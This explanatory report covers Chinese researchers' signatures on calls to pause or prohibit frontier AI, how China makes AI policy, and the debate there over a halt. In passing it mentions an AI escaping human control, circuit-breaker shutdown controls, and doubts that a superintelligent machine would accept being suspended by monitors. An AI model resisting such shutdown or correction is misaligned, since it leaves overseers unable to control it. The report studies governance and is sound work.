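# Chinese scientists and institutions in calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI

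## The calls for a halt, and how AI policy is made in China

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and public figures have signed a series of open letters about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Two of the best-known letters come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 the institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of the largest systems, and in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers at Chinese universities and institutes have signed letters of this kind, although their government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. The level of support in China affects whether a halt could work, since it would achieve little if only one of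 the two leading AI powers stopped.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors". If the laboratories could not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, but it did not make this a formal test for resuming work.

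Nine days later the institute narrowed the request in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market, and it would affect only the few developers able to train systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Nobody had defined that phrase, so the institute suggested measuring the computation used in a training run and applying the pause above some threshold. It answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. Chinese developers were well behind OpenAI at the time, so a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would probably have stopped few, if any, of them in the first six months.

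On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was not addressed to anyone in particular and did not call for a halt or any other specific measure. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and their companies went on training larger models. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of guardrails, institutions and global action. In its newsletter the following week, the centre supported legal liability for developers and a human power to override AI decisions, again without mentioning a pause. AI professors from Chinese universities also signed the statement, which is evidence that they took extinction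 risk seriously but not that they supported a halt.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further than the 2023 demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It sets no end date and does not specify whether companies or governments should act, who would judge that scientists agree, or whose public must consent. The last omission matters for a country like China, where a government could claim public support without holding a vote.

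Even the signatories describe the 2025 statement differently. One, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom the institute had consulted on the 2023 letter, as saying that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The wording favours the stricter reading, because the ban would stand until both conditions were met, however long that took. Russell's interpretation still helps explain why someone who opposes bans in general might have signed.

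### One training run under four kinds of rule

A pause, a prohibition, a red line and ordinary regulation are easy to confuse. Suppose a company has bought the chips and collected the data to train a model larger than any previous one.

Under a pause, the company can keep selling its existing models and use the chips for smaller training runs, but it may not start the large one until a fixed period ends or somebody confirms that a condition holds. Outsiders can verify the pause only if they can measure how much computation the company and its rivals use.

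A prohibition on superintelligence bans any training run that could produce a system that outperforms people at essentially everything. A company may not begin such a run until an authority lifts the ban, but it may begin any other run, even the largest in history. Somebody therefore has to judge what a run could produce before it starts, which is difficult because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

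A red line is a specified behaviour or use that must never occur, whatever the benefit. A company may still train a model, but it must test whether the model would, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. If it would, the company must fix the model or give it up. A red line can therefore lead to a halt if someone has the power to enforce it. Chinese and Western scientists recommended red lines for frontier AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

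Ordinary regulation allows a product on the market but sets conditions for building and selling it. In China, a company has to register a model and put it through tests before releasing it to the public. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, traces this system mainly to official worries about political content. Regulators also take an interest in training data. But a company can meet these kinds of requirements and still train a model of any size.

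### Who shapes AI policy

Many people besides Xi Jinping shape China's AI policy, although the usual picture of Chinese policy is that he decides and everyone else carries out the decision. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces the rules on algorithms and chatbots to their origins and describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the world creates a problem. Xi's priorities and the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party then determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions, and finally the Party and state bureaucracies write the rule. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers several times.

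The Party holds political power and exercises it through central commissions and through Party committees inside state bodies. Xi's statements set the direction, and no agency will adopt a measure that contradicts them. In 2023 Sheehan found no sign that Xi was directing the details of AI rules the way he had directed those of private tutoring or the zero-COVID policy. Experts have unusual room to discuss AI regulation, but their proposals, including any for a halt, have to fit the leadership's aim of catching up with and overtaking the United States.

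Below the Party leadership is the State Council, the rough equivalent of a cabinet. It issued the national AI development plan of 2017 and, in 2025, the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The ministries under it divide the work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government and leads the AI+ plan. Sheehan reports that the leadership gave it the coordinating task after the release of ChatGPT, without announcing this publicly.
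- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds major projects. Its expert committee wrote early statements of AI ethics.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind regulation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written and enforced most of the country's binding rules on AI. It is both a government regulator and the office of a Party commission. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The CAC mainly controls online content, but in roughly the last two years it has also paid attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Anyone who wanted a binding rule on frontier models would probably have to persuade the CAC or its superiors.

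The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, and its arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI. Journalists also take their questions to the ministry when a foreigner proposes slowing AI down. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked companies to advance their models more slowly, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Such remarks are good evidence of China's diplomatic position but weaker evidence of what domestic regulators are considering, because the ministry does not usually draft the rules that bind Chinese developers.

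State-backed laboratories and the China AI Safety and Development Association bring scientists into this system. The laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do research on AI safety and host debates about it. Several of them and their leading figures belong to the association, which launched in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Sheehan doubts that the association has power beyond that of its members.

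University advisers matter more in China than in the United States, where executives dominate the debate. Sheehan points out that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and that one of them, the computer scientist Gao Wen, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan, a professor of technology policy at Tsinghua University, as an important outside adviser to the State Council. But in comparing possible partners for talks with Washington, Sheehan observed that the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little real power, and that powerful people often have no experience of dealing with Americans or wish to do so. Scientists who sign international letters are people who deal with foreigners, so the famous ones may have less influence in China than their fame suggests.

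Finally, state media relay and explain the leadership's statements. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a *Global Times* survey of Chinese AI diplomacy, opens with a line from Xi's speech at that summer's World AI Conference and is built around it. The press can also influence regulators. Chinese journalists and academics documented the conditions of food delivery workers under algorithmic scheduling, and regulators then included protections for those workers in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

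### Which texts carry authority

The rules on deepfakes show how the kinds of text relate to each other. Face-swap videos caught the public's attention. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the concern spread through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, while regulators took stopgap measures and asked experts for options. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for action in a policy outline. The CAC published a draft regulation in January 2022 and, with two ministries, issued the final binding version that November, about five years after the concern first arose.

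Party decisions and leaders' speeches have the highest political authority but give little detail. A five-year plan ranks close to them in authority and guides the whole state. Development plans can also contain restraints. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan that regulation features prominently in the plan's chapter on emerging industries.

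China regulates AI through general laws and a series of measures on particular technologies, mostly from the CAC, and has no comprehensive AI statute. Scholars have written complete drafts of such a law. The drafts have no legal effect, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains, though foreign readers sometimes mistake them for government bills. Ministries also issue "opinions", which instruct officials and steer industry. The number of bodies that sign an opinion gives some idea of its weight. Eight bodies, including the CAC and the planning commission, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

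Technical frameworks and standards are often more important than they look. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two organisations under the CAC released in September 2025. The framework is not binding, but four months after the first version was released, the standards body had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. The index of official documents in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* lists a version 3.0 dated 14 September 2026.

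Wording can also pass from advisers to the top leadership. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee included in its non-binding ethical norms the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained nearly the same phrase.

### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), safety concerns harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. Chinese officials use *anquan* in both senses, and for political threats too. When the CAC began to require *anquan* evaluations of algorithms, the main purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect certain rights of citizens. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) says that parts of what the Chinese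 state understands as AI safety would count as unsafe in a freer society.

Readers therefore have to work out from context what an official text means by AI *anquan*. Sheehan did this for a Party decision of July 2024, which called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while AI-generated content is in a different section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public. Later commentary was less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, whereas an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

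The word *anquan* is also used to argue against a halt. Policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. An official who promises to put *anquan* first may be worried about either an uncontrollable model or a technological defeat by the United States.

### Five steps of foothold

"Foothold" here means how far the idea of a halt has entered Chinese policy. One possible scale for measuring it follows the steps from public concern to binding rule.

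| Step | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual signatures | A researcher at a Chinese institution signs a call for a pause or prohibition | A signature on the May 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| 2. Public debate | People in China argue publicly for or against a halt | General discussion of AI risk |
| 3. Expert advice that includes halting | Advisers or state-linked institutes recommend a halt, or preparations for one | Advice confined to testing, standards or research funding |
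| 4. Official language that accepts a need to be able to stop AI | A Party or government body writes that people must be able to stop an AI system | "Safe and controllable", with no mention of stopping |
| 5. A rule or agreement that can stop development | An authority can lawfully forbid or interrupt the training of a model | A power only to keep a finished product off the market |

The idea does not have to go through the steps in order. A ministry can adopt a foreign or technical source's language about stopping AI even if no Chinese adviser has yet recommended a halt. Step 2 measures attention rather than approval, so the idea reaches it even if nearly everyone in the debate rejects a pause.

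Step 4 needs the most careful reading because Framework 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, which is official language about stopping AI. These controls shut down a system that already exists, so a developer could install them and still begin the largest training run in the world.

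## Signature lists: who signed from China

Support in China for a halt has reached a first stage, individual signatures. At least six researchers in mainland China signed the pause letter of March 2023, and at least two signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025. At least four signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which does not call for a halt but shares a signatory with each of the other two.

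These numbers cover people who gave a workplace in mainland China when they signed. Surnames and nationality are both poor guides to where a signatory works. The early entries on the pause letter, as copied on an anonymous blog in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), include Mengye Ren of New York University and Hao Su of the University of California, San Diego, who work in the United States, and Ilya Vinnikov, who headed a molecular neurobiology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the most prominent signatories from Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from the institute he founded. The academy reserves that title for scientists who are not Chinese citizens. The count excludes signatories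 in Hong Kong and Taiwan because they work under different governments and different AI rules.

### False names on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute put its pause letter online before it could reliably verify signatures, and somebody entered Xi Jinping's name. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the roughly 1,800 signatures included Xi's name and that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Neither man had agreed to the letter, and LeCun said publicly that he did not support it.

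Gorrell reports other fake signatures in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the online magazine Pirate Wires. Early versions of the list had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates near the top. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told him that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name then appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The institute stopped displaying new names until its staff could catch up with the checks.

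The Future of Life Institute explained in its FAQ that people had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that some had maliciously added other people's names. It said it had improved the process, but it vouched only for the signatures at the top of the list. Most of the people who signed from China are further down. In the blog's copy, the first person from a mainland university is number 400.

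### Who signed the pause letter

Zeng Yi is the best-known researcher in China to have signed, and his signature is the easiest to confirm because he discussed it in *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), an interview with the Shanghai daily *Wen Hui Bao* (Shen, 2023). Asked why he had signed, he said that developers were pressing ahead before anyone had prepared for the risks. Zeng was a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directed a centre for AI ethics and governance. He also belonged to a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics, an international role that did not make him an adviser to the Chinese government.

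Journalists in Hong Kong found several more signatories within weeks. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes academics and company founders from the mainland and Hong Kong who supported the letter. A reprint in Communications Today's *International Circuit* gives their job titles. The two from mainland universities were Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's AI research institute, and Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The newspaper also spoke to Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, and to two start-up heads, Zhao Yaxiong of Tricorder Observability and Chen Yongli of Edgenesis.

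The blog's copy of the list has about 1,340 entries. Besides Cai and Zhang, it includes three people with mainland affiliations whom the newspaper did not mention: Jia Xiaoxuan, an associate professor at Tsinghua; Liu Hao, a researcher at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou; and Vinnikov. These five people account for about one in 270 entries, and none of them listed a government post.

The copy is useful but flawed. Several people appear twice, and the description of a retired American senator is attached to two names. Some signatories with Chinese names gave no employer, and others gave a small organisation without saying where it was. More importantly, Zeng is missing, although he said he had signed, so the copy must be incomplete. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is missing too. He may have signed, since the copy is early and incomplete, but he should not be counted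 as a signatory without better evidence. The Future of Life Institute eventually collected 31,810 signatures, so the true number from mainland China is probably higher than six.

### Who signed the statement on extinction risk

TechNode (2023), a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed when the statement came out. They were Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Zhang was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and a former president of the internet company Baidu.

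The Center for AI Safety has since added a fourth mainland academic, Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Its list also includes Alvin Wang Graylin, who ran the China business of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. Neither name is displayed in a copy of the page from 31 May 2023, so both men probably signed later.

That older copy includes Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. He is not an academic and TechNode left him out of its three, but he matters because his organisation connects Chinese and foreign researchers. The Center for AI Safety also had signatures from two philosophers at universities in Hong Kong, Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, and an assistant professor at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan.

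The centre emailed each signatory to verify their identity. This check proves only that someone controls an address, but it would have stopped the crudest fakes on the pause letter.

Zeng is the only one of the four academics with a documented signature on the pause letter as well. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan may have acknowledged the risk but rejected a pause, or they may never have received the letter or had time to consider it.

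### Who signed the superintelligence statement

Two years later, more prominent people signed a stronger demand. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese scientists who supported the prohibition. Yao is a Tsinghua professor who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and he helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by an American non-profit concerned about superhuman AI, also lists Zeng and Xue Lan among the association's leaders.

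It is less certain that Zeng and Xue signed the 2025 statement. Xue's signature would matter more, because he advises the State Council from outside government. MIRI points out that both men have expressed concern about the dangers of superhuman AI, but that does not show that they signed.

No reliable count of signatories exists for mainland China as a whole. The Future of Life Institute once reported 71,390 signatures worldwide, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the total later reached 134,015. Most signatories are members of the public, so readers could learn little about Chinese scientists even from a full count of Chinese names.

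The table lists the ten mainland researchers whose signatures have some documentary support. The evidence is weakest for the last three because it comes only from the blog.

| Signatory | Post around the time of signing | Call | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Pause letter; extinction-risk statement | Shen; Center for AI Safety |
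| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor and head of AIR, Tsinghua University | Extinction-risk statement; superintelligence statement | Center for AI Safety; Asia Business Daily |
| Andrew Yao | Professor, Tsinghua University | Superintelligence statement | Asia Business Daily |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Extinction-risk statement | Center for AI Safety |
| Jianyi Zhang | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Extinction-risk statement | Center for AI Safety |
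| Cai Hengjin | Professor, Wuhan University | Pause letter | Communications Today; Career Settler |
| Zhang Yizhe | Associate professor, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Pause letter | Communications Today; Career Settler |
| Jia Xiaoxuan | Associate professor, Tsinghua University | Pause letter | Career Settler |
| Liu Hao | Researcher, Zhejiang Lab | Pause letter | Career Settler |
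| Ilya Vinnikov | Associate professor, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Pause letter | Career Settler |

### Signatures in 2026

Chinese scientists continued to sign international texts in 2026, but the best-documented ones call for less than a halt. Zeng, by then also the founding dean of an AI safety and governance institute in Beijing, signed a declaration by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures. The declaration says that AI is here to stay and urges governments to change its course. In April, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took part in a London meeting where the scientists present signed a statement on AI-enabled attacks. According to Tsinghua AIR, the statement called on countries to work together against the spread of cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

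A third text, a letter about the speed of AI development published in July 2026 by employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, did not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted companies to have the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. The signatories worked for American companies, so the letter is weak evidence about opinion in China.

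The 2025 statement stayed open for signature, and more Chinese researchers may have joined it during 2026.

### Who is missing

The heads of the leading Chinese developers did not join their American counterparts in signing the extinction-risk statement. Nobody in charge of a major Chinese AI company appears among the names that the Center for AI Safety displayed at the launch, or in the early copy of the pause letter. According to China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), leading Chinese technology companies had already said on 30 March 2023 that they did not want a pause or a slowdown.

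The missing signatures are more informative for some companies than for others. Alibaba and Zhipu were already building large models in the spring of 2023. Moonshot was just starting, and DeepSeek did not exist until that July, so its missing signature in 2023 is uninformative. By October 2025 all four were established developers. A call for prohibition from any of their heads would have been major news, so it is unlikely that one of them signed unnoticed.

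A few Chinese entrepreneurs did sign the pause letter. Chen's company, Edgenesis, works on the internet of things (everyday devices and machines connected to a network), and Zhao's sells cloud software. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would hardly have affected either business. Of the signatories, Zhang Ya-Qin comes closest to being a leader of a large Chinese AI company, but he had left Baidu for Tsinghua before he signed anything.

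The names displayed on the two 2023 lists also include no serving mainland officials. Elsewhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu and Tang in Taiwan signed the extinction-risk statement, and a Brazilian diplomat signed the pause letter. A Chinese official would have run a much greater risk by publicly departing from the leadership's line, so one would expect none to sign even if some privately sympathised.

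No university or laboratory, Chinese or foreign, signed the 2023 lists as an institution. Both organisers collected the names of individuals, who added their employers so that readers could identify them. The absence of Chinese institutions therefore doesn't show that they refused to sign.

The organisers' choices may also have kept the Chinese numbers low. The Future of Life Institute offered its pause letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese. Its staff wrote the text after consulting a few Western experts, and the other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. Researchers without foreign contacts were less likely to be asked. China has many AI researchers but supplied only one in every 270 signatories, and some of that gap probably comes from who saw the letter.

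### What a signature can show

A genuine signature shows that a person publicly supported a text on a certain date, but not that they agreed with every line. Zhang Yizhe told the South China Morning Post that he did not agree with everything in the pause letter and had signed to support the concerns it raised about AI security. He hoped for a better way to coordinate large companies' work on language models, which is much less than a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute accepted that some signatories had such reservations.

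A signature also does not commit the signer's employer. Three DeepMind research scientists, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, appear near the top of Career Settler's copy of the pause letter, and nobody took their names as a promise by Google. Likewise, Jia's signature does not commit Tsinghua, even though the Chinese state has far more control over a university than Google's shareholders have over a scientist's opinions.

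Because of that control, some readers might treat a Chinese signature as a hint of official approval, and some evidence supports this reading. *Wen Hui Bao*, a Party-controlled newspaper, printed Zeng's case for a pause under a headline about his signature. Zeng and Yao have since helped to lead an association with state backing, and signing a foreign letter evidently did not ruin Zeng's career. But this is evidence of tolerance, and officials can tolerate a view without holding it. A scientist whom foreigners trust is also useful to a government that wants a voice in international debates. Only a document or an official's own account would show that anyone in government had encouraged the signatures.

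Signatures can still affect policy without official approval. The Carnegie Endowment credits senior Chinese figures who signed the extinction-risk statement and attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain with making AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. The extinction-risk statement could have this effect more easily than the pause letter because officials could agree with all of it without changing their plans for AI.

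## Essays and interviews: the arguments made in China for and against a halt

The public argument in China about halting AI began within days of the 2023 pause letter and was still going on in December 2026. Some signatories have explained why they wanted development to stop for a time, while other scientists, executives and advisers have explained why it should continue. This exchange puts the idea of a halt on the second step of the foothold scale, public debate. The two sides' positions partly overlap, because some opponents of a pause would accept limits on certain kinds of AI and some signatories wanted something milder than a halt.

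### Why some scientists wanted a pause

Zeng Yi explained his signature to Shen, the *Wen Hui Bao* reporter, in May 2023. Generative models were improving so fast, he said, that a potential risk could turn into a real one within weeks. He thought a six-month pause was necessary to think and to deal with some of the dangers. He did not believe six months would be enough to prevent them all, but he thought a pause would be much better than no preparation.

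Zeng's argument concerns current AI systems and does not depend on AI becoming smarter than people. He described these systems as information-processing tools that look intelligent but have no real understanding. He worried that people were already using them to replace human decision-makers, although a tool cannot bear responsibility for a decision. He also said that fabricated content had badly damaged social trust, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. He proposed safety rules, legislation, testing and technical safeguards. These are all ordinary regulation, so he seems to have wanted the pause mainly to give people time to put them in place. A month earlier he had surveyed other people in China for their opinions in *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

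Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University expected far more of the technology. He told the South China Morning Post he believed AI would outgrow human imagination in only a couple of years, though some people thought it would take decades or even centuries. He said nobody could "simply pray" that a smarter AI would still have compassion for people. His proposal, which did not include a halt, was for people to evolve alongside AI in the metaverse, a shared virtual world, and coach it to be good. It is hard to see how that would work, and it has little to do with the letter he signed.

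Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong had a more practical reason. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy on assessment and homework. "We're not banning this forever," he said. Unlike a company training frontier models, the university could do this without asking any rival to do the same.

Foreign scholars also brought the case for a pause to Chinese universities. Tsinghua AIIG, the AI governance institute that Xue Lan heads, publicised Stuart Russell's argument in *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell, who sits on the institute's academic committee, had asked Microsoft whether its system was pursuing its own internal goals, and the company replied that it had no idea. The institute did not necessarily agree with him. The same month, its deputy dean, Liang Zheng, told *Wen Hui Bao* that people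 had handled the risks of new technology many times and need not worry too much.

### Signatories who lead AI research

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further than Zeng had in 2023, because the statement they signed would ban superintelligence until both of its conditions are met. The ban would not cover other kinds of AI.

Both men also help to advance the technology. The page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and of two Tsinghua units, the College of AI and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Zhang founded Tsinghua's AIR. Signing the statement is consistent with this work because it does not restrict any other AI research. But a broad reading of the ban would reduce both men's research opportunities, so they had some reason not to sign.

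Nobody has drawn a clear line between the research they lead and the research they want to ban. In a talk on large models published by Tsinghua AIR, the speaker estimated that general AI might be ten or even twenty years away. The speaker also listed "autonomous intelligence" among the coming trends, meaning models that plan tasks, write code and improve their own next version. A laboratory could pursue each of these abilities for ordinary commercial reasons and still end up with a system that the statement would prohibit.

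According to Tsinghua AIR, Yao, Zhang and the other scientists at the London meeting in April 2026 also expected attackers with limited technical skill to acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent this, because such attackers could use much weaker systems.

Other academics take superintelligence seriously but propose alternatives to a ban. A Fudan University report published in July 2026 treats it as a risk tied to human existence and recommends ethical contracts between people and machines. Monitors would watch for friction between the two sides, suspend any conflict and leave the decision to people. This assumes that a superintelligent machine would accept the suspension, which people who worry about loss of control doubt.

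### Zhou Hongyi's case for carrying on

The best-known rejection of the 2023 letter came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. He published it on the social network Weibo on 30 March 2023, the day after Western newspapers began reporting the letter. According to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), he wrote that although he worked in security, he firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development".

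Zhou argued that GPT would start an industrial revolution more important than the internet, and that the productivity it brought would decide how competitive countries were, so China had to catch up. He thought Chinese companies needed about two years to reach the level of GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, reports the same argument and adds that Zhou wanted China to continue developing its own language models. Zhou also thought that the evolution of AI no longer depended on what any individual wanted, which would make a call for restraint pointless.

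Zhou rejected the pause even though he thought AI could threaten humanity. Five weeks earlier, he had said that ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened humanity within two or three years (Shi, 2023, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*). In the post rejecting the pause, he predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and might evolve into a new species (Jiang, *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*). He admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would cause.

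These predictions are hard to reconcile with his advice. If a conscious and threatening machine might be two or three years away, and China needed two years to reach GPT-4, then the time to worry would come almost as soon as China caught up. Zhou's conclusion makes sense only if falling behind other countries is worse than the danger from the machine, as he asserted, or if China cannot affect that danger by stopping, as he hinted. His main line is close to the Party saying about development and *anquan*, and it works because he treats economic weakness and an uncontrollable machine as the same kind of threat.

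Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, opposed the letter on principle. He told *Global Times* that nobody should call for technology to stop advancing, because human civilisation should be able to move forward. This objection applies to any halt, however short or well designed. Zeng would presumably answer that each step in the technology needs a matching step in ethics and safety, as he told *Wen Hui Bao*, and that in 2023 ethics and safety had fallen behind.

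### Would a halt preserve the American lead?

By 2026 the most common objection was about the motives of the Americans asking for a slowdown. After Amodei's appeal in September, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported, Republican politicians replied that the United States would lose its edge over China if it stopped. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who believed both sides aimed to contain China and keep the United States ahead.

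The argument against a halt is roughly that the United States leads and China is closing the gap, so slowing down together would keep the United States ahead. On this view, safety cannot be the real concern of the people proposing a slowdown, because they also want to restrict China by other means.

The claim about restrictions is well supported. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), which covers the Foreign Ministry's angry reply, describes Amodei as asking Washington to curb China's AI capabilities. But this does not show that the safety concern is false, because a person can believe both that AI is dangerous and that China should not be the first to build it.

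A halt would preserve the American lead only if it also stopped Chinese companies, and the 2023 pause would have barely restricted them. If Zhou was right about the two-year gap, a six-month pause by the leaders would have cut it to about eighteen months, provided Chinese companies kept up their pace. Zhou also said that a moratorium would not hinder China. The complaint that a halt would lock in the American lead was therefore a weak objection to the 2023 letter.

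The case against a halt became stronger as Chinese models improved. In *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, Li (2026) places Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in the same leading group as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That may overrate the model, but the gap is now a matter of months. A limit at the frontier would soon restrict Chinese developers as well. They also have less access to advanced chips, and a pause would not change that. However, China would gain from a slowdown that only American companies observed, which was the only kind that had started by late 2026.

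Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, signed none of the letters but gave the best reply from the Chinese side. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019 that people would find a way to control AI if China and the United States worked together with everyone else. But if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Her remark, which she repeated in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), implies that an advantage over the rival is worth little if neither side controls the machines, though she did not conclude that either side should stop.

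### Could anyone check that the others had stopped?

Chinese critics have mostly treated verification as a question of trust. In September 2026 Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. The analysts it interviewed saw the calls for a slowdown as a commercial manoeuvre.

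The charge of hypocrisy is now harder to sustain, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their work. On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports this along with Altman's statement that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". But nobody in Beijing could have observed these delays from outside, and an American would have the same trouble checking a Chinese company.

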